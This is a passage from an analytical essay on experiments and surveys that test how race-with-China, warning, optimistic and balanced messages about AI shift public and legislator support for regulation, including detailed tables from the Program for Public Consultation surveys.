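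For the same reason, the race argument may be stronger than the nationalism article's weak results suggest. The opening may already have had whatever effect a race message could have, leaving the article little to add. Even the statement about military investment reminded people that the country might fall behind China.

The opening was also a rather mixed message. It did not say that the United States should win the race, and its list of surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons might have frightened some readers as much as it stirred their patriotism. It may have acted partly as a warning itself, which would make the two warning articles look less effective than they would have been on their own.

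No group read both the nationalism article and one of the warnings, so the experiment did not test a full argument for racing against a full argument about its dangers. Zhang and Dafoe asked about military spending and diplomacy, not about regulating AI companies. Someone who supports cutting the Pentagon's AI budget might still accept the claim that safety tests on commercial systems would help China.

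### Emails to state legislators

Arguments about the race with China are often addressed to legislators. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), fear of falling behind had become "a powerful political argument against AI regulation" among leaders of both American parties by August 2025. In 2021, two political scientists tested whether a message about competition would get more attention from state legislators than one about ethics.

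In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300 of them. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports the results of this field experiment, which took place during the legislators' ordinary work rather than in a survey.

Each office received one of six emails at random. Three used a competition frame, which stressed AI's economic and geopolitical importance, and the other three used an ethics frame, which stressed its effects on society and people's rights. Within each frame, one email told a story, another offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the third, the control, gave only some background on the think tank and a link to its website.

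The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar about AI in December 2021. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, clicks to register for the webinar, and attendance.

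Compared with the background emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. The researchers concluded that the two worked equally well, although many people expect legislators to rely on experts for such a technical subject. Like the 27% in the earlier experiment, these are relative increases. If, hypothetically, 10% of offices had engaged with the background emails, a 34% increase would mean that 13.4% engaged with the stories.

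The competition and ethics frames produced equal engagement, regardless of the legislator's party. The experiment was large enough to make that result somewhat informative. If the researchers divided the offices evenly, about 3,650 received each frame, and the margin of error on the difference in response rates was at most about 2.3 percentage points. But if few offices responded, a gap smaller than that could still be large in relative terms.

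Schiff and Schiff were surprised that the ethics frame did as well as the competition frame, given how much policymakers talk about AI as a source of innovation. Their result is evidence against the idea that legislators in 2021 would pay attention to AI only if someone presented it as a race. But since all six emails used one frame or the other, we can't tell whether both frames increased engagement by the same amount or neither made any difference.

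### Why engagement is not agreement

A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an aide, was interested, but not what the legislator thought. Someone who read about the rivalry with China might have decided that the state should attract AI companies by regulating them less, or that it should spend more on technical education. A legislator might also have opened the story about Williams to prepare a reply. Schiff and Schiff measured attention, although they sometimes describe their messages as persuasive.

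The ethics emails described a wrongful arrest, which is a present harm to an identifiable person rather than a future catastrophe. Legislators can prevent similar cases with familiar tools such as limits on police use of facial recognition, and they may not have been as interested in a story about human extinction. The competition emails were milder than the race argument that politicians make today, because they did not argue against regulation. No office received both messages, so the experiment measured how much attention each one attracted on its own, not what happens when they compete.

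Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Stories and expert information attracted more interest in states with less experience of AI policy. This suggests that a first message may matter most where legislators have not yet taken up the issue, which is true of fewer states now than in 2021.

The similarity between the parties may also reflect when the experiment was run. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early AI policymaking in the United States as apparently bipartisan. Surveys that ask officials for their opinions can also reveal divisions that clicks do not, because members of two parties can be equally curious about AI and still disagree about what to do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local officials, not state legislators, in which support for regulating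 AI rose from 2022 to 2023 but was lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

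## An experiment with optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements in three countries

Bingaman and colleagues used one-sentence messages with almost equal and opposite effects, so their results could not show how opposing messages about AI combine. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with longer messages and about six times as many people. The researchers surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024, and randomly assigned them to read an optimistic statement about automation and AI, a pessimistic one, a balanced one covering both hopes and fears, or nothing.

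The statements were about jobs and wages. None mentioned extinction or loss of control, so the results do not show how people respond to a catastrophe warning. But the survey compared a warning, a reassurance and a mixture of the two with a control group, so the results can show whether the mixture had the effect that the separate effects of the warning and the reassurance would predict.

### Three speeches by an invented politician

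Before anyone read a statement, participants answered questions about robots, AI and employment. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next five years and 24% expected it to increase them. All participants also wrote a short opinion on how automation and AI were affecting jobs. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, classed 37% of these answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced, 11% as optimistic and 29% as expressing no clear view.

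Each statement was a short speech by a fictitious politician, who made a prediction and then a promise:

- In the optimistic speech, automation and AI would raise productivity, create jobs and free workers for the creative part of their work. The politician promised policies to promote the technology and said that "misplaced fears" should not stop it.
- In the pessimistic speech, jobs would disappear, wages and working conditions would get worse, and the gains would go to "tech tycoons". The politician promised policies to protect workers.
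- In the balanced speech, the effects were uncertain. The politician listed the possible gains and the possible losses, and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers from it.

All three speeches ended with the same hope for an economy "as humane as it is advanced".

Readers then had to pick the speech's two topics from a list of five. The wrong answers were easy to spot: the war in Ukraine, interest rates and cancer drugs. Readers could reread the speech and try again, but could not continue until they got both topics right. Battiston and colleagues wanted the check to reinforce the message as well as to make sure that readers had read it.

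The check also made the groups less comparable. The researchers had planned four groups of 2,900, but some people gave up at this page, which the control group never saw. The control group ended up with 3,304 people, and the three groups that read a speech were 16% to 20% smaller. Those who gave up tended to be younger, poorer and less educated. When Battiston and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, the effects became slightly stronger, but reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits such as patience.

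### Effects on demand for intervention

After the speech, participants said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64% said yes. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6 points (p = 0.033). The balanced speech, which covered both hopes and fears, raised it by 4.0 points (p = 0.001).

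Participants also wrote down two reasons for their answer. The pessimistic speech raised the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 percentage points and the balanced speech raised it by 5.5 points, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.9 points. Arguments in favor of markets or AI became more common, by 8.3 points after the optimistic speech and by 2.9 points after the balanced speech. Readers of the balanced speech picked up arguments from both sides. Some of this may be repetition, since people who have just read about job losses can easily recall that reason when asked for one.

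None of the speeches changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. Their opinions about policy seem to have changed because they thought differently about the economy as a whole, not because they felt personally threatened.

But people who want the government to intervene do not necessarily want regulation. The optimistic politician also promised government action to promote AI, so a reader who agreed with him might want subsidies. The optimistic speech raised support for tax credits and subsidies for innovation by 3.3 points, and the balanced speech raised it by 3.6 points.

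Participants could choose any number of policies from a list of nine. Stricter rules for AI and social media and breaking up the big technology companies were the two that come closer to regulation. Among people who passed a separate attention check, support for these constraints rose by 2.5 points after the pessimistic speech, 2.4 points after the optimistic one and 4.8 points after the balanced one. As in the May 2024 experiment with news articles, a message about AI's benefits did not reduce support for regulating it.

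### Adding or averaging

The pessimistic speech gives W, the effect of a warning alone, and the optimistic speech gives C, the effect of a counter-message alone. The balanced speech can stand in for B, the effect of both, although it did not simply put the other two speeches side by side. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, that averaging and addition would each predict for the balanced speech.

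| Outcome | W (pessimistic) | C (optimistic) | Average of W and C | Sum of W and C | B (balanced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants policymakers to intervene | +6.7 | −2.6 | +2.05 | +4.1 | +4.0 |
| Mentions job losses | +12.1 | −2.9 | +4.6 | +9.2 | +5.5 |

Battiston and colleagues did not make this comparison. The averages and sums are simple arithmetic on their published effects, and the margins of error that follow are rough estimates based on group sizes.

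For intervention, the balanced speech had almost exactly the effect that addition predicts. But the 95% margin of error on the gap between its effect and the sum is about 3.5 points, so a match this close is partly luck. Averaging predicts an effect about two points smaller than the actual one, and the margin of error on that gap is about 2.2 points. Addition fits better, but averaging remains possible.

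For job losses, however, the balanced speech had an effect of 5.5 points, between the average and the sum but much nearer the average. The effect was 3.7 points below the sum, slightly more than the margin of error of about 3.4. Averaging is therefore compatible with both outcomes, while addition fits only the question about intervention. Different rules may also apply to the two outcomes. People can add up reasons for and against intervention when they answer yes or no, but they have only two spaces to write reasons, so an argument for markets may take the place of one about jobs.

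Excluding people who made three or more mistakes on the comprehension check gives the same pattern. Among the rest, the balanced speech raised demand for intervention by 6.1 points, close to the sum of 6.3. It raised mentions of job losses by 9.9 points, closer to the average of 8.0 than to the sum of 16.0. This confirmation is only partly independent, because most of the participants are the same. The control group had no comprehension check, so the exclusions removed careless readers only from the groups that read a speech.

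Comparing B with the sum has another weakness. Suppose that reading any political speech about AI changes an answer by d points, whatever its content, perhaps because it reminds people that politicians could do something. W and C then each include d, so their sum includes it twice, while B includes it only once. The average also includes it once, so it is the fairer comparison.

Such a general effect probably occurred for some of the nine policies. Among people who passed the attention check, support for redistributive policies, such as a minimum wage or higher unemployment benefits, rose by 2.7 points after both the optimistic and pessimistic speeches and by 2.9 after the balanced one. Speeches with opposite messages are unlikely to have made equally good cases for redistribution. More likely, reading any speech made people take the list of policies more seriously, or the comprehension check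 drove away people who would have chosen few policies.

### Different results in the three countries

Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar across the three countries, but that is hard to reconcile with their appendix's separate estimates for each country of demand for intervention. The table gives these estimates in percentage points, each with a margin of error of about four points. The averages and sums are again simple arithmetic.

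| Country | W (pessimistic) | C (optimistic) | Average | Sum | B (balanced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +6.3 | −5.7 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Germany | +2.7 | −2.4 | +0.15 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Italy | +10.8 | +0.4 | +5.6 | +11.2 | +8.5 |

In Germany, none of the speeches had a clear effect. In Italy, the pessimistic and balanced speeches both had large effects, while the optimistic speech had none. The balanced speech's effect was 8.2 points larger in Italy than in Germany. That difference is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Much of the balanced speech's overall effect therefore comes from the Italian respondents.

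The American results, which matter more for the US debate over AI regulation, are less encouraging for people who issue warnings. The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention by almost as much as the pessimistic speech raised it, and the balanced speech's effect of 2.8 points was not significantly different from zero. Because W and C are nearly equal in size, the American sample cannot show which rule is right. The one-sentence messages of 2020 had the same problem.

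### Effects on willingness to sign a petition

Many people who agree with a campaign never do anything for it, so Battiston and colleagues offered participants a choice of three real Change.org petitions, which matched the three speeches. One called for policies to promote technological change, another for policies to protect workers from it, and the third for a balance between the two. Participants could also decline to sign any.

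In the control group, 45% were willing to sign a petition, with 17% choosing the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. The table shows how each speech changed these shares, in percentage points. Asterisks mark effects statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Speech | Any petition | Pessimistic petition | Balanced petition | Optimistic petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
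| Optimistic | −3.0* | −2.3* | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| Balanced | −3.5* | −1.4 | +1.3 | −3.4* |
| Pessimistic | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −0.9 |

The pessimistic speech, which had the largest effect on demand for intervention, did not significantly increase willingness to sign anything. The optimistic speech reduced willingness to sign, and the balanced speech reduced it by about as much. In terms of W, C and B, the counter-message dominated, because adding a warning to the reassurance did not restore any of the lost willingness.

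The declines looked equal but had different sources, though. After the optimistic speech, the clearest drop was in the number of people willing to sign the pessimistic petition, presumably because some felt less need to protect workers. After the balanced speech, the optimistic petition lost more than a quarter of its supporters. Reading about possible job losses seems to have put them off campaigning for AI, but it did not lead many of them to campaign against it.

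Several things could explain why the pessimistic speech changed opinions about policy without persuading more people to sign. A signature is public, so it takes more commitment than saying that politicians should intervene. The people most likely to sign a petition to protect workers probably already believed that AI threatened jobs, so they had little to learn from the speech. Someone the speech had just convinced might agree that politicians should act but not care enough to sign. The balanced politician also stressed that nobody knows what will happen, which gives people a reason to wait.

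Participants' beliefs about which petitions were popular may also have affected their choices. In a later survey, participants, even those who had chosen the optimistic petition, guessed that the balanced and pessimistic petitions had attracted the most signatures. Battiston and colleagues suggest that the optimistic speech did not help its own petition because people may be reluctant to join a cause they believe is unpopular.

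Nearly 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3%, or 320 people, did. One reason is that the polling company did not allow a link to the petitions until the end of the survey. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to the speeches people had read, so they do not know whether any speech changed how many people signed.

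### Whether talking about AI demobilizes voters

Battiston and colleagues conclude more broadly from the petitions that politicizing AI reduces political engagement and polarization. They think this helps explain why party leaders in the three countries had said so little about AI. A politician who raises the subject might win agreement but lose active support.

The evidence supports this only for the optimistic and balanced speeches, because the pessimistic speech did not reduce willingness to sign. Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points and the share choosing the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. The researchers examined more than a dozen subgroups, so some could show significant effects by chance. But the 7.7-point increase is about four times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce even with that many comparisons.

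The claim about polarization depends on how the researchers measured it. They multiplied the share of people in the optimistic camp by the share in the pessimistic camp, and then by four:

Polarization = 4 × optimistic share × pessimistic share

The index equals 1 if the population splits evenly between the two camps and 0 if either camp is empty. It was 0.331 for the opinions participants wrote before reading anything. The index for the petitions was 0.037 lower than in the control group after the optimistic speech, 0.095 lower after the balanced one, and 0.013 higher after the pessimistic one.

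A lower index does not necessarily mean that people have become more moderate. If every signer chose the pessimistic petition, the index would be zero. In this experiment, the balanced petition's share of the people willing to sign rose by 3.9 points after the optimistic speech and 6.1 points after the balanced one, mainly because the other petitions lost supporters. The number of people choosing the balanced petition hardly changed.

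### Prior beliefs and lasting effects

The speeches mostly influenced people who had initially disagreed with them. The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention only among those who had written pessimistic opinions beforehand. The pessimistic and balanced speeches increased the likelihood of mentioning job losses, mostly among those who had been optimistic. Optimists can learn of a risk they had not considered, whereas people who already expect AI to destroy jobs have little room to become more worried.

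This differs from Sniderman and Theriault's finding that people who heard both sides tended to follow their existing principles. Opinions about AI and jobs may have been less settled in 2024. The effects did not differ significantly between left-wing and right-wing participants, which also suggests that people had not yet learned which position their party took. If parties take clearer sides on AI, the same speeches might have different effects.

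Willingness to sign a petition fell mainly among people who had expressed no clear view beforehand. They may be the easiest supporters for a campaign to lose, since a few reassuring sentences could be enough to dissuade them from taking part.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy opinions between the groups. With a sample that size, however, they could easily have missed a four-point difference.

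### A compromise is not an argument between two sides

The balanced speech differed from two-sided exposure because the balanced view is a position of its own, with its own policy program. *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), the plan that Battiston and colleagues registered before the experiment, associates this view with the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. On this view, the effect of AI on jobs will depend on whether governments steer the technology toward helping workers or replacing them.

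The balanced speech came from a single politician who had already weighed the two cases and found merit in both, whereas a voter who hears two rival politicians has to decide which of them to believe. This politician did not call the fears misplaced, as the optimistic one did, and described the gains and losses more briefly and tentatively than the one-sided speeches did. The politician also promised "thoughtful interventions", which may itself have encouraged people to say that policymakers should intervene. The close match between B and the sum of W and C could therefore result from that promise rather than from the way people combine arguments.

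A fairer test would show people the full optimistic and pessimistic speeches, from two different politicians and in random order. Opinion might then end up closer to one side than it did after the compromise statement. Chong and Druckman's work suggests that the result would depend on which speech people found more persuasive.

Compromise is also easier on jobs than on catastrophe. A government can subsidize AI and retrain the workers it displaces, so a voter can accept most of both speeches. It is harder to find a middle position between someone who thinks AI might kill everyone and someone who thinks the idea is absurd. People may still do so by settling on a small but real chance of disaster. But even a small chance of extinction could justify strict rules, so a reply that halved people's estimates of the danger might not halve their support for regulation.

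### Other experiments that combined messages

A smaller experiment on AI and art has a similar design and a similar problem. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans in December 2022 and showed most of them one of four real tweets about AI image generators. In the first, the founder of an AI image company argued that AI art is real art. In the second, an artist was "extremely concerned" about how human the images looked. The third, from CNN, reported artists' anger that companies had used their work to train AI. The fourth, from The New York Times, gave two sides of a dispute between a man who won an art prize with an AI-generated image and the artists who accused him of cheating. A control group of 211 saw no tweet.

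On a scale of support for AI art from 0 to 4, the "real art" tweet raised support by 0.23 points and the concerned artist's tweet lowered it by 0.28. The CNN tweet lowered it by 0.16 points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.07). People who saw the two-sided tweet scored 0.08 points below the control group, which was also not significant. Brewer and colleagues concluded that competing frames can cancel each other out.

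Their data fit that conclusion but also fit others. With the "real art" tweet as C and the concerned artist's tweet as W, addition predicts an effect of −0.05 points and averaging predicts −0.025. The margin of error was about 0.18 points, too large to distinguish either prediction from zero. The two-sided tweet also concerned cheating in a competition, which neither one-sided tweet mentioned, so it did not combine their arguments. The experiment does show that people who saw the two-sided tweet were 0.31 points less supportive of AI art than those who saw only the case in its favor.

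The 2020 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues is still the closest thing to a test of a catastrophe warning against a counter-message. Some participants also saw pictures with the text, either of everyday products such as Amazon's Alexa or of menacing AIs from films such as *The Terminator*. The pictures made no clear difference on their own, but they changed the effect of the text, which could matter for campaigners.

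Support for AI was highest, at 2.70 on the scale from 0 to 4, among people who read the optimistic sentence and saw pictures of Alexa and Apple's Siri. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the warning and saw pictures of the film villains. This 0.48-point gap is more than twice the 0.18-point gap between the two sentences overall. These were the most extreme of 16 combinations of text and pictures, so chance probably exaggerates the difference. Even so, a warning and an equally strongly worded reply might not be equally persuasive if one has a more fitting picture.

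A quick poll by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, dealt more directly with arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the poll, arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand increased people's estimates of the danger the most. Arguments about dangerous new AI agents had less effect, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst.

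Some participants also saw counterarguments. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an AI-written summary of the poll, reports that these people lowered their estimates of the risk more often than they raised them. Among people who saw no counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%. If the counterarguments caused the difference, they more than offset the warnings. But unless AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, other differences between the groups could explain it. People's estimates also depended on whether they answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, and this variation could easily obscure an effect as small as 1.3%.

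None of these studies used the race argument, and none tested a catastrophe warning against a separate message that AI is overhyped. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read a catastrophe warning, a hype or race argument, both, or neither.

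## Surveys that present the strongest arguments for and against AI regulation

In some surveys on AI regulation, every respondent reads a full set of arguments for and against it before saying whether they support it. The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, has run two such surveys, one of 3,610 registered voters in February 2024 and one of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. In both, majorities found most of the arguments against regulating AI convincing, but larger majorities then supported the regulation.

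### From briefing to verdict

The Program for Public Consultation calls its method a policymaking simulation because respondents go through some of the same steps as a legislator. According to its *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, respondents receive a short briefing on each proposal, evaluate arguments for and against, and then recommend what their elected officials should do. The program's *Artificial Intelligence: A National Survey of Registered Voters* (2024) says that experts on each side reviewed the entire text to check that the briefings were accurate and balanced and that the arguments were the strongest being made. The program made changes in response.

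One of the proposals would require the government to test AI programs before companies or agencies use them to make important decisions about people. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the questionnaire for the later survey, shows how respondents decided whether to support it.

Respondents first read about AI's abilities and benefits, such as new drugs and several trillion dollars of economic growth. They then read that some experts feared AI programs could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, while others thought these concerns were "exaggerated and an overreaction". The briefing set that dispute aside and described problems that had already occurred, such as AI programs breaking regulations or treating some groups unfairly. It explained that a government can act after a product harms someone or try to prevent the harm, as it does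 by requiring tests of new drugs.

The proposal covered new AI programs that would help make decisions such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance coverage for medical treatment. The government, or an independent tester it had verified, would check that each program followed regulations and best practices, protected private data and had no unintended biases. A program that failed the check could not go into general use.

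Respondents then read ten arguments, alternating between the two sides. The first argument in favor was that AI programs could harm millions of people and that the government should take the same preventive approach as it does with drugs and chemicals. The opposing argument was that these programs are "nothing like new drugs" and mostly do tasks that humans used to do, often better. On this view, the government should wait for clear evidence of a problem because "being so cautious will hurt innovation" and raise prices. Respondents rated each argument on a four-point scale from "very convincing" to "very unconvincing", with no neutral option.

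After the tenth argument, respondents read a summary of the proposal and rated it from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (very acceptable), with 5 meaning "just tolerable". The final question was "In conclusion, do you favor or oppose this proposal?"

### How each argument about testing scored

The table shows the percentage of people who found each argument very or somewhat convincing. The 2024 figures come from the Program for Public Consultation's slides for that survey.

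| Argument | 2024: all | Republicans | Democrats | 2025: all | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For: prevent harm, as with new drugs | 86 | 86 | 89 | 83 | 83 | 86 |
| For: companies cut corners on safety | 84 | 82 | 88 | 84 | 86 | 84 |
| For: AI errors have already ruined lives | 87 | 87 | 88 | 84 | 86 | 84 |
| For: companies use AI to exploit customers | 87 | 85 | 90 | 82 | 85 | 83 |
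| For: AI programs are often biased | 81 | 77 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 79 |
| Against: caution will hurt innovation | 51 | 53 | 49 | 60 | 65 | 57 |
| Against: industry can act faster than government | 59 | 66 | 53 | 64 | 69 | 60 |
| Against: do not overreact to a few hiccups | 56 | 57 | 54 | 62 | 66 | 60 |
| Against: the market will solve the problem | 49 | 52 | 45 | 59 | 66 | 54 |
| Against: bureaucrats would gain too much power | 66 | 68 | 62 | 69 | 73 | 69 |
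| **Favored testing in the end** | **81** | **76** | **88** | **79** | **84** | **81** |

In 2025, 79% of respondents favored testing and 20% opposed it, although between 59% and 69% found each argument against it convincing. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents.

In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), program director Steven Kull concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. This fairly describes opinion after people had read both sides, but it does not mean that the arguments produced that opinion.

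### Why people can find both sides convincing

In 2025, 69% of respondents found the argument about bureaucrats convincing, but 79% favored the testing proposal it was used against. Because those shares add up to 148%, at least 48% of respondents must have done both. That means at least about seven in ten of those who found the argument convincing still supported testing.

These responses can be consistent. Someone might accept that testing will delay useful products and raise prices, and that untested programs will wrongly deny people loans or medical care. If wrongful denials seem worse to them than delays, they will favor testing. Respondents rate whether an argument offers a good reason, but their verdict depends on how much that reason matters compared with the others.

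People may also have found the opposing arguments less convincing than the totals suggest. In 2025, 19% to 25% found each argument against testing "very convincing", compared with 33% to 47% for each argument in favor. Most people who found an opposing argument convincing called it only "somewhat convincing", and some of them may have been undecided but chose that answer because the survey had no neutral option.

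Each argument also contained several claims, and some were hard to deny. The argument about overreacting began with the claim that any new technology will have "some hiccups". A respondent could agree with that and ignore the conclusion that existing laws are enough.

Some of the support was also lukewarm. Although 79% of respondents favored the proposal, only 70% gave it a score above 5, so at least 9% of respondents favored a proposal they had rated no better than "just tolerable". A person torn between the two sides might well answer that way, and a simple majority figure doesn't distinguish them from an enthusiast.

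### Why a convincing argument may not change anyone's mind

In 2025, the more convincing a group found the arguments against testing, the less it opposed testing, which suggests that ratings are a poor guide to persuasion. The averages in this table are calculated from the published ratings of the five arguments on each side.

| Group in 2025 | Average share convinced by arguments for testing | Average share convinced by arguments against | Opposed testing |
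|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 83% | 68% | 16% |
| Democrats | 83% | 60% | 19% |
| Independents | 74% | 56% | 37% |

Independents were the least likely to find the arguments on either side convincing, and the most likely to oppose testing. They were also more likely to have read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI (46%, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats). A low rating from someone who pays little attention to AI may reflect indifference or general distrust rather than disagreement with a particular argument.

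The change among Republicans between the two surveys also casts doubt on using ratings of arguments to gauge support for regulation. On average, 59% of Republicans found the arguments against testing convincing in 2024, and 68% did in 2025. Their average for the arguments in favor stayed at 83%, yet their support for testing rose from 76% to 84%. The two samples came from different online panels, and only the 2024 sample was limited to registered voters, so the changes may partly reflect who took part. But the results give no sign that Republicans became less willing to regulate as they found the arguments against it more convincing.

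Ratings do have some value. Chong and Druckman used them to choose strong and weak frames before their experiments, and the strong frames had more influence. In the Maryland surveys, too, the side with the higher ratings won the final vote. But ratings cannot distinguish people who were persuaded by an argument from people who liked it because they already agreed.

Suppose 80% of people find one argument for testing convincing, but nearly all of them already favored testing. Only 40% find a second argument convincing, but a quarter of them had opposed testing until they read it. A campaign that chose by ratings would use the first argument, even though it would win over almost nobody and the second would win over 10% of people.

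The program could have measured this by leaving one argument out for a random half of the sample. If 79% of people who read the argument about the danger to innovation had favored testing, compared with 84% of those who didn't, that argument would have lowered support by five points among people who also read the other nine. This could have happened even if both halves had rated the remaining arguments equally convincing.

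### Innovation and exaggerated danger

The argument about innovation was one of the weaker ones against testing, but the share of respondents who found it convincing rose from 51% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. It also included claims about prices and about AI doing some tasks better than humans, so it combined an argument about benefits with a complaint about costs.

The surveys did not ask people to rate the hype argument directly. In 2025, 62% found the closest argument, about hiccups and overreacting, convincing. But that argument played down mistakes by existing programs, such as the software that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. It did not include the claim that human extinction is a fantasy, so the 62% figure does not show how many people would find LeCun's position convincing.

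Another part of the 2024 survey covered an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Under the treaty, countries would make sure that operators could always shut these programs down, and an international agency would inspect the programs. The briefing presented both sides of the dispute over catastrophe. It described the fear that such programs could escape human control and the view of some experts that this fear was "neither realistic nor based on any evidence". It then cited a recent survey in which more than half of AI experts saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction.

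The table shows the results, in percent, for this treaty and for a proposed federal agency to oversee AI. The program asked about both in 2024 but not in 2025.

| Proposal and argument, 2024 | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treaty on large-scale AI** | | | |
| For: countries must cooperate to prevent disaster | 85 | 84 | 87 |
| Against: inspections would violate national sovereignty | 58 | 62 | 54 |
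| Favored in the end | 77 | 71 | 84 |
| **Federal AI agency** | | | |
| For: one agency could prevent lasting harm | 85 | 83 | 87 |
| For: it would help the US lead on global standards | 80 | 76 | 85 |
| Against: it would duplicate work and stifle innovation | 51 | 52 | 49 |
| Against: companies could influence one agency more easily | 61 | 62 | 60 |
| Favored in the end | 74 | 68 | 81 |

The argument for the treaty included a warning that powerful AI programs could "go rogue", decide that humans threatened their survival and "try to take us out". It also included warnings about hackers disabling electrical grids and deepfakes disrupting other countries' politics. Someone who worried only about hackers could have found it convincing, so the 85% doesn't measure how many people accept that AI could wipe out humanity.

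After reading a briefing that contained both a warning of catastrophe and a brief argument that the danger is hype, 77% of respondents favored a treaty with intrusive inspections. It is unknown how large that majority would have been if the briefing had omitted either the warning or the hype argument.

### Arguments about foreign rivals

The survey asked people about innovation, bureaucracy and the market, but none of its arguments about testing mentioned China. This is a serious gap in a survey meant to include the strongest arguments, because the government was using the race with China to argue against regulation. When the program published the 2025 results, it noted that the White House had just released an AI Action Plan that opposed regulation, saying it would keep the United States from dominating AI. Other pollsters have since asked people to choose directly between safety rules and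 the lead over China.

The nearest equivalent was in the questions about a treaty to ban weapons that can fire without a human decision. One argument against the treaty was that countries or terrorist groups that cheated or refused to sign would gain an advantage, so "We should not tie our arm behind our back." The table shows the results in percent.

| Weapons treaty | 2024: all | Republicans | Democrats | 2025: all | Republicans | Democrats |
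|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For: autonomous weapons are too risky | 89 | 89 | 91 | 81 | 81 | 83 |
| For: existing international law is not enough | 77 | 74 | 81 | 74 | 78 | 75 |
| Against: AI is more accurate, and rivals would gain an advantage | 54 | 56 | 52 | 60 | 65 | 58 |
| Against: existing treaties already protect civilians | 60 | 61 | 59 | 64 | 68 | 62 |
| **Favored in the end** | **81** | **77** | **85** | **74** | **75** | **77** |

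(The 2024 slides swap the "in favor" and "against" labels on the two arguments about existing law. The table puts each on the side that its text supports.)

The argument about rivals also claimed that AI weapons would hit fewer civilians and keep soldiers off the battlefield, so its 60% rating in 2025 cannot be attributed to fear of foreign powers alone. Between the surveys, support for the treaty fell by seven points, and respondents found both opposing arguments more convincing and both supporting arguments less so. Ratings and support therefore moved together, which they did not do among Republicans on testing. The opposing arguments may have become more persuasive, or people who had turned against the treaty for other reasons may have rated the arguments against it more highly.

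Concern about American leadership can also increase support for regulation. In 2024, 80% of respondents, including 76% of Republicans, were convinced by the argument that a single AI agency would help the United States lead in setting global standards. One argument for testing was that it would strengthen confidence in American AI products. The surveys did not pair these arguments with a race argument on the same proposal, so their high scores do not show which would be more convincing. They do suggest that campaigners for safety rules can appeal to national competition too.

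### No baseline, and a fixed order

The surveys had no control group and did not ask whether people favored a proposal before they read the arguments. In 2025, the opening questions covered respondents' backgrounds and how much they had heard about AI and the concerns about it. The final figures therefore show opinion only after people had read both sides' arguments. They cannot be used to estimate the effects of the warning (W), the counter-message (C) or the two together (B).

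Neither the 2025 questionnaire nor the 2024 report mentions varying the order of the arguments. In the questionnaire, the section on testing opens with an argument in favor and closes with the one about bureaucrats, the highest-rated argument against. If coming last is an advantage, the order helped the opponents of testing, and 79% may be a slight underestimate of support.

Other features may have helped the supporters. The briefing compared testing AI to testing drugs, which was also the main point of the opening argument in favor, so opponents had to argue against a comparison already presented as background. The supporters' case also included vivid examples, such as people who lost their homes after software wrongly accused them of fraud, while the opponents relied mostly on general principles. Expert review for accuracy would not necessarily correct that difference.

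The closest thing to a baseline is a later poll, the Program for Public Consultation's *National Common Ground Surveys* (2026). In February 2026, it asked roughly 2,000 American adults about similar proposals, describing each in a sentence or two without giving arguments. The table compares the percentages who favored each proposal.

| Proposal | After arguments, 2024 | After arguments, 2025 | Without arguments, 2026 |
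|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of new AI programs | 81 | 79 | 78 |
| Government audits of AI programs in use | 77 | 78 | 74 |
| Federal AI agency | 74 | – | 80 |
| Treaty on large-scale AI | 77 | – | 77 |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | 81 | 74 | 79 |

(Audits had no arguments of their own, but respondents in 2024 and 2025 had just read those about testing.)

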